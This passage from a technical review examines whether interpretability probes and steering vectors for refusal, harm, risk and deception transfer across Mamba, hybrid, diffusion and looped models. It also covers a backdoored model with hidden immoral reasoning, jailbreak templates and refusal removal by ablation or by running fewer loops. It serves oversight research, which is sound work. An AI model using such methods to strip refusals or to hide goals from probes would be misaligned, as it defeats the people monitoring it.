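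All five vectors increased measured autonomy, and the persistence and deference vectors moved the measures of their own traits in the wrong direction. Yap concludes that the five traits mostly reduce to one axis of agency, from deferring to the user to acting independently. The model's choice of tools still differed somewhat between vectors. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, while under the tool-use vector, applied at a higher strength, 88% were web searches.

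Two of these results support the sceptic. Vectors aimed at five traits mainly changed whether the model asked or acted, the most conspicuous choice in these scenarios. The risk vector only suppressed the model's usual behaviour, although its probe had an R² of 0.795. If a linear method can detect an ordinary attitude to risk but not control it, we have less reason to expect it to control a hidden goal.

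However, part of the agency axis may come from how Yap measured autonomy. A scenario counted as autonomous whenever the model did not ask the user anything, even if it took no action. The unsteered model made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios, compared with 70% under the risk vector. A vector that merely disrupts the model can therefore appear to make it more autonomous. Deference was the same measure reversed. Yap acknowledges the overlap but says that separate counts of tool use and risky actions show the same pattern. The share of risky actions rose significantly under all five vectors, but tool use rose significantly under only three.

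The risk vector's failure also has several possible explanations. Yap's prompts varied how willing the model was to try new approaches, expand the task and tolerate uncertainty, but Yap measured behaviour by the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files. The vector might have changed the trait without changing that share. The prompts also came from a small set of templates, so the probe may have learned their wording. The vector could also be the wrong kind. Yap did not try a mean-difference direction, which Bosco and Srinivasan used to control refusal in Falcon-Mamba when a detector's weights did not work. Yap also did not test random vectors of the same size, which would have shown how much any vector that large disrupts the model.

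The results give no evidence that the recurrent layers in particular are harder to steer. The risk vector and the more successful tool-use vector came from the same recurrent layer. Of the two vectors taken from attention layers, the deference vector produced new behaviour but the persistence vector did not. Yap did not repeat the experiment on a transformer, and Braun found that many behaviours are also hard to steer reliably in transformers.

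### Refusal and code correctness outside standard transformers

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with sub-networks and leaves attention unchanged. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found an effective refusal direction in all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. A direction from a single sub-network reproduced 78% of the effect on average when they could choose where to apply it. The method worked despite the change in architecture, but the concept tested was again refusal.

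Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over several passes, so a token can depend on text to its right as well as its left. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) refitted a refusal direction in three of these models and used it to control refusal. In the one model they tested across languages, a direction from English prompts also worked on Chinese ones. The direction had no effect when applied to Llama 3, an ordinary transformer, and they conclude that such representations depend on the architecture.

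That conclusion does not follow, because Shnaidman and colleagues did not learn a map between the two activation spaces. A direction transferred without such a map would probably fail between two separately trained transformers too.

Other work on diffusion models has used similarly visible concepts. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes one direction for harmful contexts and another for safe responses. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steered with individual sparse-autoencoder features, which a language model had described from the words that most activated each one. Features found this way correspond to recognisable patterns in text almost by definition. In the deepest layers, steering with them worked better than it did in comparable ordinary models.

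Program correctness is a more demanding concept, because readers often cannot judge it without running the code. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) probed six diffusion models as they wrote code. It compared passing and failing attempts at the same problem, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising hard problems. Probes at the best layer of each model had an AUROC between about 0.68 and 0.82. In one model, a probe could also distinguish working programs from versions broken by small edits, such as changing "<" to "<=", with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69.

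Steering with this direction did not improve the code. The model passed 43.3% of its tests without steering, 38.8% when pushed towards "correct" and 29.8% when pushed towards "incorrect". Random directions of the same size left the rate at 42.9%, which shows that this direction does affect the model, but only for the worse. That makes the result more informative than the failure of Yap's risk vector. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict is too coarse to repair a program, since one failure may need a different boundary condition and another a new algorithm. Similarly, a direction that detects lies might not make a model honest if different lies need different corrections.

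Correctness is also a property of the program, and the model's confidence predicted it about as well as the probe did. This result provides little evidence about whether a probe could find something the model was hiding.

### Models that reason in hidden states

Looped models apply the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, trained a probe to recognise harmful requests in one of these models. The probe's AUROC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after all four.

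Continuous-thought models feed an activation vector back in as the next input instead of a written word. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that linear probes can read the intermediate result of a two-step calculation from these hidden thoughts. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that a linear map can recover much of the content of the corresponding written steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) uses a probe for malicious instructions. Each of these probes targets the content of the task or the request.

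*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) came closest to testing a latent property. Ramjee trained a continuous-thought model, based on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, on stories about moral choices. The arming trigger, a special token, was meant to start immoral reasoning while leaving the answer moral. A second token, the release trigger, allowed an immoral answer only if the model was already armed. The model gave moral answers 94.2% of the time with neither trigger, 91.7% with only the arming trigger and 12.4% with both.

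Ramjee trained the probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested them on distinguishing armed prompts from ordinary ones, where nearly all the answers in both groups were moral. The AUROC was 0.951 at the first hidden thought and fell steadily to 0.651 by the sixth. Ramjee interprets the decline as a sign that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it.

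The arming trigger appeared in every positive example and no negative ones, in both training and testing. Any unusual token might leave a trace in the first thought that then fades, and a probe for that trace would produce the same pattern of scores without detecting any immoral reasoning. The model's answers show that the arming trigger changes something important inside the model, but not that the probe detects that change. A better test would train the probe with one arming trigger and test it with another, and include a token that the model had learned to ignore. Even a clean result would not show that the method works with a recurrent memory, because GPT-2 is a transformer.

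### How far the premise holds

Researchers have tested concepts besides refusal, harm and sentiment on recurrent and hybrid models, as the table shows. The right-hand column gives the concept closest to a latent property in each case.

| Type of model | Concepts tested | Closest to a latent property |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | refusal, harm, multiple-choice attitudes, language and tone, correct answers | a correct answer that the model withholds |
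| Hybrid | refusal, harm, five agent traits | attitude to risk |
| Mixture-of-experts | refusal | none |
| Diffusion | refusal, harm, general text features, code correctness | whether a program works |
| Hidden reasoning | harm, malicious instructions, intermediate results, content of reasoning steps, immoral reasoning | immoral reasoning behind a moral answer |

The premise is therefore too strong if it means that researchers have tried only easy concepts, but it is accurate for latent properties. None of these studies tested a linear method on a goal that was inactive at the time, or on an intent to deceive that neither the prompt nor a trigger revealed. A few recent experiments have begun to test such properties in hybrid models, using secrets trained into the models.

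Only one of the harder tests, the one with Alice and Bob, included a closely matched transformer, and probes did about as well on Mamba as on that transformer. The steering failures with risk and code correctness are weak evidence against transfer because they had no such comparison. The anomaly detector's lower scores on some of Mamba's tasks are the clearest sign of a difference between architectures, but those scores depended heavily on which probe supplied the detector's inputs.

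## Whether similarity between architectures falls as concepts grow more complex

Most tests of linear methods on new architectures start from a concept that a researcher has chosen. Researchers can avoid this choice by automatically splitting each model's activations into thousands of features, then checking how many features in one model have a counterpart in the other. The best-known comparison of this kind found that complex features match less well than simple ones between a transformer and a Mamba model. But complex features also match less well between two transformers of the same design, so the weaker matching alone is not evidence that the architectures differ.

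### Finding features without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and a score for an activation vector x:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The autoencoder adds up the directions, weighted by their scores:

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training reduces the difference between x̂ and x and penalises large scores, so most features are zero on any given token. The score works much like a linear probe and the direction like a steering vector, but researchers don't have to decide in advance what the feature should represent. They infer that afterwards, either themselves or using a language model, from the passages where the feature is most active.

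### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, a state-space model with 24. Both models learned from the same collection of text and split it into the same tokens, so their activations can be compared token by token. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer, then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched every layer of Mamba for the feature whose activity was most closely correlated with it:

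ρᵢ = maxⱼ E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(uⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the activity of Pythia's feature i and uⱼ that of Mamba's feature j, E is the average over all tokens, and μ and σ are each feature's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the text had six tokens and Mamba had three features:

| Feature | Activity on the six tokens | Correlation with the Pythia feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | |
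| Mamba A | 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Mamba B | 2, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| Mamba C | 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, 0 | −0.46 |

The Pythia feature's score is 1.00 because A follows its pattern at half the strength. Without A, the score would be 0.71, although B is active on exactly the same tokens as the Pythia feature.

Picking the best match from about 590,000 candidates will produce some correlation by chance, so Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) also matched Pythia's features against random autoencoders in the conference version of the work. They estimated that the average score with random autoencoders would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time.

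Two comparisons showed how high the similarity score could be without a change of architecture. One matched Pythia with a second Pythia, trained from a different random starting point on the same data in a different order. The other matched two sets of autoencoders trained on a single Pythia. In the original experiment, the average score was 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba, 0.76 between the two Pythias and 0.81 between the two sets of autoencoders. The table adds results from the conference version. Top-k autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest feature scores on each token instead of penalising large ones.

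| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythias | Two sets of autoencoders on one Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, web text (OpenWebText) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Small models, mixed text (SlimPajama) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Small models, computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Small models, top-k autoencoders | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

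In the first row, the average score between architectures is 0.26 below a perfect score. Of that gap, 0.19 is present even when both sets of features come from the same model. Retraining the model adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds only another 0.02. In the larger models, changing the architecture lowers the score by more, 0.055, although every score is higher than in the small models.

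Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart pointed in a similar direction. The pairs shared 42% of features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger. Autoencoders with a penalty on large scores, the kind in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, had more shared features than top-k ones did. A feature with no counterpart in another model's autoencoder may therefore still exist in that model.

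More than 60% of Pythia's features had scores against Mamba within 0.05 of their scores against the second Pythia. On SlimPajama, the change was between −0.23 and +0.07 for 90% of features. If the other 10% are split evenly between the two ends, about 15,000 of Pythia's 295,000 features scored more than 0.23 lower against Mamba. Thousands of features may therefore depend more strongly on architecture, even though the average effect is small.

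Wang and colleagues repeated the Mamba experiment with RWKV-169M and found nearly the same pattern. The scores were slightly lower, which they attribute to the training of the autoencoders or to some unknown factor.

### The decline also appears within one architecture

To measure complexity, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o the ten passages where each feature was most active and asked it for a rating. In the original version, the scale ran from 1 to 5:

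| Rating | Kind of feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a single token | an opening bracket |
| 2 | one word in several spellings or languages | mentions of dogs |
| 3 | a phrase or category | website addresses |
| 4 | a high-level structure | return statements in code |
| 5 | varied contexts with one theme | feelings of togetherness |

Features with scores close to 1 were mostly very simple, such as those for a single punctuation mark, digit or word ending. As complexity rose, the correlation between Pythia and Mamba fell, but so did the correlation between the two Pythias. The fall between Pythia and Mamba is therefore not, on its own, direct evidence that complex concepts transfer poorly between architectures.

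As with the deception probes, only a loss beyond the one between transformers can be due to architecture. For features of complexity c, let s(c) be the correlation lost because autoencoders differ, t(c) the further loss from retraining the model, and a(c) the further loss from changing the architecture. If these losses add up, the average correlations are:

between two Pythias: 1 − s(c) − t(c)

between Pythia and Mamba: 1 − s(c) − t(c) − a(c)

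Subtracting the second from the first leaves a(c). Suppose simple features averaged 0.96 between the Pythias and 0.95 between Pythia and Mamba, while complex ones averaged 0.50 and 0.47. The Pythia-Mamba score would fall by 0.48 from simple to complex features, but the loss due to architecture would rise only from 0.01 to 0.03.

These numbers are invented. Wang and colleagues plot the comparisons by level of complexity, but their figures for the difference between them combine all levels. These figures therefore show that architecture has a small effect on average, but not precisely whether the effect grows with complexity.

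Wang and colleagues also interpret a difference near zero as a sign that a feature is consistently present in both architectures, but a feature can have a difference of zero without a good match in either model. For example, it could score 0.2 against both Mamba and the second Pythia. The subtraction can show that architecture isn't the cause of a poor match, but a feature for deception with these scores might still fail to transfer, even between two transformers.

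The lowest-level features match best in these results, which complicates the claim that only salient, high-level concepts transfer. Refusal and harm would rate much higher on the complexity scale than an opening bracket, yet refitted linear methods can read or steer them in Mamba models. A refitted probe has labels and can combine many features, so it does not need any single feature to have a close match in the other model. Being high-level is therefore different from being easily matched, and a concept's success in feature matching does not predict its success with refitted linear methods, or the reverse.

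### Reasons to doubt the effect of complexity

Features with similar meanings may still have a low correlation. In one matched pair with a correlation of only 0.355, the Pythia feature responded to particular kinds of intellectual works and the Mamba feature to words related to books, videos and events. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features for the same broad theme often prefer different examples, like the Pythia feature and Mamba B in the six-token case. Single-token features have less room to differ in this way. Part of the decline in similarity may therefore come from using correlation to compare features for broad themes. Wang and colleagues also could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because a truly unmatched feature is hard to distinguish from a matched but abstract one when both have low correlations.

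Another measure gives nearly the opposite result. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked which features reappeared with a similar direction. Features that almost never reappeared were mostly simple textual triggers. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for features that almost always reappeared. For the word "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. The unstable features were also active less than half as often as the stable ones, so rarity may have mattered more than complexity.

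The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared directions within one model, while Wang and colleagues mainly compared activity between models. When Wang and colleagues compared two sets of autoencoders on one Pythia model, complexity had a weaker effect, and single-token features scored lower on average than features at the next level of complexity. Which features match best therefore depends partly on the method.

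Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together spanned much the same subspace each time. For example, two autoencoders could describe the same plane with pairs of perpendicular directions, one pair rotated 45 degrees from the other. No direction in one pair would have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other, although both pairs span the whole plane. A linear probe can use any weighted sum of the directions, so it could read the same concept from either pair.

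Rare concepts are a more serious problem for predicting from these results how well hidden goals would transfer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders find only some of a model's features and that the rare ones they miss might differ between models. Even a rare feature that an autoencoder finds is hard to match. If it is active on just one of the million tokens, it has a correlation of 1 with any Mamba feature active only on that token, whatever the two represent. The autoencoders are also biased towards high-variance features, so they are less likely to find a seldom-used goal at all.

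The complexity scale does not cover hidden goals either. Wang and colleagues left level 5 out of their graph because very few features received that rating, and a reader can recognise even a feeling of togetherness in the text. The models are also tiny by current standards and were trained only to predict ordinary text, not to act as assistants or conceal anything. The 2.8-billion-parameter results make it less likely that the overall similarity is specific to small models, but they do not address the other limits.

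Matched features can also take part in slightly different computations. After text such as "A B … A", both Mamba and transformers can predict B by looking up what followed the earlier A. Wang and colleagues found that the two use much the same method, but Mamba writes information about B into its memory one token later. A probe on Mamba's memory at one position might therefore miss information that is clearly readable at the next.

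### Newer comparisons

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130M align with a feature in Pythia-70M. This is the most striking recent figure, but also the least informative. They measured the overlap between two features over ten million tokens, dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its overlap with at least one Pythia feature exceeded 0.35.

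But the best overlaps were all between 0.23 and 0.41, and Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing this range. They had no random baseline. A Pythia feature active on every token would have an overlap of 0.4 with any Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens, whatever either represented. Even the simplest features overlapped by no more than 0.41, which is odd because Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.95 for more than a quarter of Pythia's features. The autoencoders also differed in size, with 32,768 features for Pythia and 12,288 for Mamba, which makes a chance match easier to find.

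Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about hybrids in *SharedSAE*. They trained one set of 32,768 features on four transformers with one to two billion parameters each. Each model had its own conversion between activations and features, but training encouraged all four to use the same features for the same text. They then kept the features fixed and fitted only a new conversion for the hybrid Qwen3.5-2B. The shared features explained 97% as much of the variance in the hybrid's activations as an autoencoder trained specifically for it.

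The hybrid can again be compared with transformers added in the same way. When Ognev and colleagues left out each of the original four transformers in turn and added it later, the average was 98%. For Hunyuan-1.8B, a transformer from another laboratory, it was 101%. The hybrid was one to four percentage points lower, a difference too small to attribute to architecture when only one hybrid was tested.

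They also report how closely particular features' activity in an added model correlated with their activity in each of the original four. The table compares the hybrid with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat-trained version of one of those four.

| Feature | Hybrid (Qwen3.5-2B) | Transformer (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional wording, such as "would" | 0.95–0.98 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Positive judgement | 0.87–0.88 | 0.84–0.91 |
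| Negative emotion | 0.80–0.85 | 0.79–0.89 |
| Hedging and conjecture | 0.75–0.82 | 0.74–0.86 |

The feature tied most closely to one word matched best, and broader features matched less well, but the features ranked in the same order and had similar correlations in the hybrid and the transformer. The Llama model has an advantage because its unmodified version was among the original four. Hunyuan has no such advantage, and its correlations for the three broader features were within 0.03 of the hybrid's. This pattern fits the idea that the kind of concept matters more than the architecture, though four features are a very small sample.

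These four came from a search by Ognev and colleagues for 13 families of concepts that earlier interpretability work had reported. They accepted a feature only if it responded in all four transformers and the passages that activated it most confirmed its meaning. Most candidates failed, often because the feature responded to a related topic instead of the concept. In those cases no single shared feature isolated the concept, but a probe trained on labeled examples might still have found it in each model.

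Some abstract features did match across models. In another test, a labeller described 90 features separately for each of the four transformers, and for 88 of them all four descriptions named the same concept. Fifteen of the 90 represented abstract topics or patterns of discourse. However, Ognev and colleagues chose the candidate features partly because their activity correlated well between models, so the test doesn't show how often abstract features match.

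The order of simple and complex features was different again for steering. Features for broad topics, such as geological strata, changed the output of several transformers in the expected direction, but features that detected particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not at any strength. The simplest features are often the easiest to match across architectures, but they may be useless for controlling a model.

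*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) warns that crosscoders, a standard method for learning a shared set of features from several models, overestimate shared structure when two models' activations differ substantially. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this problem by reserving some features for each model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B.

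Some of the features found in only one model of a pair were clearly high-level. Llama had one for American exceptionalism, Qwen had one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The method labels some features as exclusive by design, and in tests on artificial data it produced more false positives than a standard crosscoder. But steering with these three features changed the behaviours they were expected to affect.

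By contrast, Jiralerspong and Bricken used the shared features to translate a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, where it worked. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with that vector, so a behaviour can transfer as a combination of features even when none of them represents it alone.

All of these models are transformers, despite the paper's title. The political features and the copyright refusal probably come from differences in training data and in what each developer rewarded. Such differences could also give two models with the same architecture different hidden goals.

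## Carrying harm, refusal and deception directions from one model into another

Researchers have transferred harm and refusal directions from transformers to state-space, recurrent and hybrid models with little loss. The evidence that deception directions transfer comes only from transformers and has weaker controls. Part of this difference may come from the concepts themselves, and part from the prompts used to fit the map between models, which strongly affect which directions transfer.

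### A harm probe in three other architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan trained a linear probe to detect harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. They ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through Llama and Falcon-Mamba-7B, fitted a rotation between the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. On new prompts, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 1.00 in Falcon-Mamba, the same as a probe trained directly on that model. It also scored 1.00 in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and in the hybrid Zamba2-7B.

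A high score is easy to get on this task because the harmful prompts came from a list of harmful instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday requests, so the two groups differ in wording and style. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore also tested pairs of prompts with the same template and similar length, where only one prompt requested a harmful action. A probe that used only surface features scored 0.54 on these pairs, close to guessing, while the carried probe still scored 1.00.

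They also checked whether the rotation could produce this result without any real correspondence between the models. They refitted it on mismatched prompts, pairing Llama's activations on one prompt with Falcon-Mamba's on another, and the carried probe's AUROC fell to 0.33. Shuffled controls scored 0.43 in RWKV-6 and 0.52 in Zamba2. The rotation therefore needs matching prompts, but these controls do not show how detailed the match between the models is. Pairing each harmful prompt with a different harmful one, and each harmless prompt with a different harmless one, could still let the rotation align the average difference between the groups.

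A harder test left out one whole category of prompts at a time. Averaged over eight categories, the carried probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both scored 0.95. On the hardest category, the carried probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe 0.78. The two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across categories, which Bosco and Srinivasan take as evidence of a shared representation. But some categories may be hard for any harm detector, and two unrelated detectors would then also score low on the same ones. It is stronger evidence that the carried probe scored nearly as well as Falcon-Mamba's own in every category, despite coming from a model with a different architecture.

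Removing the carried direction also weakened the target model's refusals more than removing a random direction did. The effect was clear in Falcon-Mamba and less clear in RWKV-6.

Experiments on transformers provide evidence for a more detailed match. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried individual facts between models. When a model reads "The capital of Germany is", its activation at "Germany" works like a key that later layers use to look up "Berlin". Cheng and colleagues took another model's activation at "France", rotated it, scaled it by a single factor, and substituted it for the first model's activation at "Germany". The transfer counted as successful if the first model's answer changed to "Paris".

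Activations for a subject such as "France", carried from one model into another by a rotation, worked in a median of 41% of cases across 20 pairs of models. The models' own activations worked in 55%, so the carried ones did about three-quarters as well. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. A single rotation therefore kept thousands of people, places and works distinct enough for another model to use, which is much more than aligning one boundary between harmful and harmless. An unconstrained linear map did significantly better than the rotation in only one pair and significantly worse in eleven. However, all twelve models were transformers, and the prompts named the subject of every fact.

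Cheng and colleagues also fitted the rotation on only the 256 directions of greatest variance in each model, which kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Most of the usable information was therefore in these directions, but the loss of about a quarter of the accuracy shows that the lower-variance directions also corresponded between models to some extent.

### When labels are scarce

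Carrying a probe across is only worthwhile if it saves work or gives a better result than training a new one. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two approaches in Falcon-Mamba with between 4 and 64 labelled prompts. They used the prompts either to compute a mean-difference direction in Falcon-Mamba itself or to fit a map from Llama, where they had plenty of labels for estimating the direction. They tested both approaches on a category of harm missing from the labelled prompts.

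The carried direction's AUROC was 0.032 to 0.046 higher than the new one's at every number of prompts. The difference was larger at a fixed threshold with 5% false alarms on harmless prompts, where the carried direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the new one caught 62.8%.

This advantage disappeared when the test prompts were of the same kind as the labelled ones, because both directions were then nearly perfect. The carried direction helped with unfamiliar harm, presumably because the prompts labelled for Llama covered more kinds of harm than the few labelled for Falcon-Mamba. Carrying a probe from model organisms to a suspected model would require the same kind of generalisation, but the result for harm comes from only one pair of models.

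A good AUROC also does not guarantee a usable detector. Bosco and Srinivasan wrapped harmless requests in a jailbreak template, and detectors trained only on plain prompts flagged every one, in both transformers and in Zamba2. Adding wrapped harmless requests to the training data fixed this everywhere except at the output of Zamba2's Mamba layers, where the detector still flagged them all. This could be a difference between architectures, but they had only one version of Zamba2 to test, so it could equally be a quirk of that model.

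### Estimating the direction from a layer's own output

Only a direction estimated from a single layer's output controlled refusal. That output comes from the selective scan in Falcon-Mamba and from attention in a transformer. To find out why only this direction worked, Bosco and Srinivasan separated where they estimated the direction from where they added it, and kept the size of the added vector constant.

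The test used a jailbreak that succeeded on 98% of harmful prompts in both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral-7B. A direction estimated from a layer's output cut the success rate in Falcon-Mamba to 6%, whether it was added to that output or to the residual stream. In Mistral, it cut the rate to 15% when added to the output and 23% when added to the residual stream, a difference within the margin of error. With a direction estimated from the residual stream, the rates were 100% in Falcon-Mamba and 48% in Mistral. Adding this direction made Falcon-Mamba's text degenerate, and the automated judge tends to count such text as compliance, so the 100% does not mean that the model gave useful harmful answers.

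A likely reason is that the residual stream is a running sum, so a mean difference in it combines the mean differences in everything earlier layers have added. Suppose earlier layers contribute a difference of (5, 0), because harmful and harmless prompts are about different topics, and one layer adds (0, 1), which triggers refusal. The difference in the stream is then (5, 1). Pushing along it far enough to move the refusal coordinate by 1 also moves the topic coordinate by 5, which could easily disrupt the text. The mean difference in the layer's own output is (0, 1), so pushing along it doesn't move the topic coordinate. This explanation also fits Bosco and Srinivasan's finding that the direction from the residual stream could work over a narrow range of small pushes.

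But the rule does not hold for every model. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) estimated refusal directions from the residual stream of eleven transformers. The directions worked in ten of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the direction made the model refuse 99% of harmless requests. The exception was Mistral-7B, which rarely refused harmful requests to begin with. Differences in layers, prompts and strengths may explain why the two studies got different results for Llama.

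Probes can also detect harm in parts of a model that do not control refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe on the step size Δ, which sets how much of the current token the layer writes into memory, scored 0.95 on the prompts matched for wording, but holding Δ constant left refusal unchanged. Bosco and Srinivasan chose layers by testing how well each one separated prompts labelled harmful from those labelled harmless. An investigator looking for a hidden goal would have no such labels in the suspected model, and so would have no comparable way to choose layers.

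### What the map was fitted on

The choice of prompts for fitting the map can matter more than the choice of models. Armstrong and colleagues carried three directions between all 110 ordered pairs of their eleven transformers, which came from five families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One direction made models refuse, one picked out correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and one separated positive from negative film reviews. They fitted an unconstrained linear map with a penalty on large weights, without using labels from the target model.

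For refusal and correct answers, they measured how much of the effect of the target's own direction the carried one reproduced:

R = (carried effect − effect with no direction) / (own effect − effect with no direction)

If a model's own direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 80%, and a carried direction raises them to 40%, R is 50%. A negative R means the carried direction did worse than using no direction. The table shows how R changed with the prompts used to fit the map. For sentiment, the table gives accuracy instead of R, and the target's own probe had an accuracy of 89.5%.

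| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers (ARC, school science) | Correct answers (TruthfulQA) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other data sets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

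Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions was enough, on average, to transfer the full refusal effect between language models. The mathematics problems alone might have suggested that refusal does not transfer. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so pushing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the result.

The low score on ARC is especially relevant to latent properties. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, but none came with a candidate answer. The correctness direction applies to a model's activations after a question followed by an answer, so the map had never been fitted on the kind of activation it had to carry. Similarly, fitting a map on thousands of conversations about a topic might not help it carry a goal that was inactive in all of them.

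Armstrong and colleagues also give a mathematical account of the effect. Let each row of X be the source model's activations on one of the map's prompts, with the averages subtracted, and let δ be the direction to carry. The penalty shrinks the map most along directions in which the prompts hardly vary. A coverage score measures how much of δ survives:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Suppose two uncorrelated activations have squares that add up to 10,000 and 1 over all the prompts, and λ is 100. The map keeps 10,000/10,100 of the first, or 99%, and 1/101 of the second, or 1%. If the two models otherwise match, the map turns the direction (1, 1) into about (0.99, 0.01), which is about 44 degrees away from the correct direction and has a coverage of 0.70. Among the refusal runs, directions with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below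 0.8 recovered 4%.

The score needs no labels from the target, but because it is computed entirely from the source model, it cannot show whether the target represents the concept at all. It can also be high when the map fails. In the earlier example of a map that explained 99% of the variance and lost deception, the source's deception coordinate varied on neutral text, so with enough prompts its coverage would be close to 1. The map still reduced the direction to zero because the target's coordinate varied independently on that text. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the same linear relation between the models holds on the map's prompts and on the prompts that define the direction. That assumption is less safe for a goal that two models acquired in separate fine-tuning than for refusal or sentiment.

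Even if the assumption holds, an investigator needs prompts on which the goal is active. These prompts don't need labels, but choosing them requires some idea of when the goal matters. Harm is an easy case because anyone can collect harmful requests.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, appear to be an exception, because they fitted their maps on benign prompts alone. They estimated a direction from unsafe to safe content in three language models, including the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, and mapped it into image and video generators. The mapped direction reduced unsafe images about as well as directions estimated in the generators from unsafe data. It concerns what a picture shows, which a reader can see in the prompt. One of their pairs, for example, contrasts a man lying still on a pavement with a bloodied corpse in the same place. Ordinary captions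 also vary in whether they mention people, injuries or death, so benign text may cover much of this difference.

A concept that is obvious in text can still transfer poorly if it is rare. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred steering vectors for languages from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. On a task pairing Czech with English, the smaller model's own vector succeeded 42% of the time and the transferred one 2%. For Bulgarian and English, the rates were 31% and 1%. Vectors for languages that were more common in a large sample of web text tended to transfer better. Differences in architecture don't explain these failures, because the two models belong to the same family. Nor does the concept being hard to notice, because anyone can see which language a text is in. The results fit the view that transfer depends on how often a concept occurs.

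### Deception probes and 48 anchor prompts

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, carried deception probes between models without fitting a map. The method, called relative representations, describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference points. Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral prompts, called anchors, through every model. If a₁ to a₄₈ are a model's activations on the anchors, any other activation h becomes a list of 48 cosines:

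r(h) = [cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a₄₈)]

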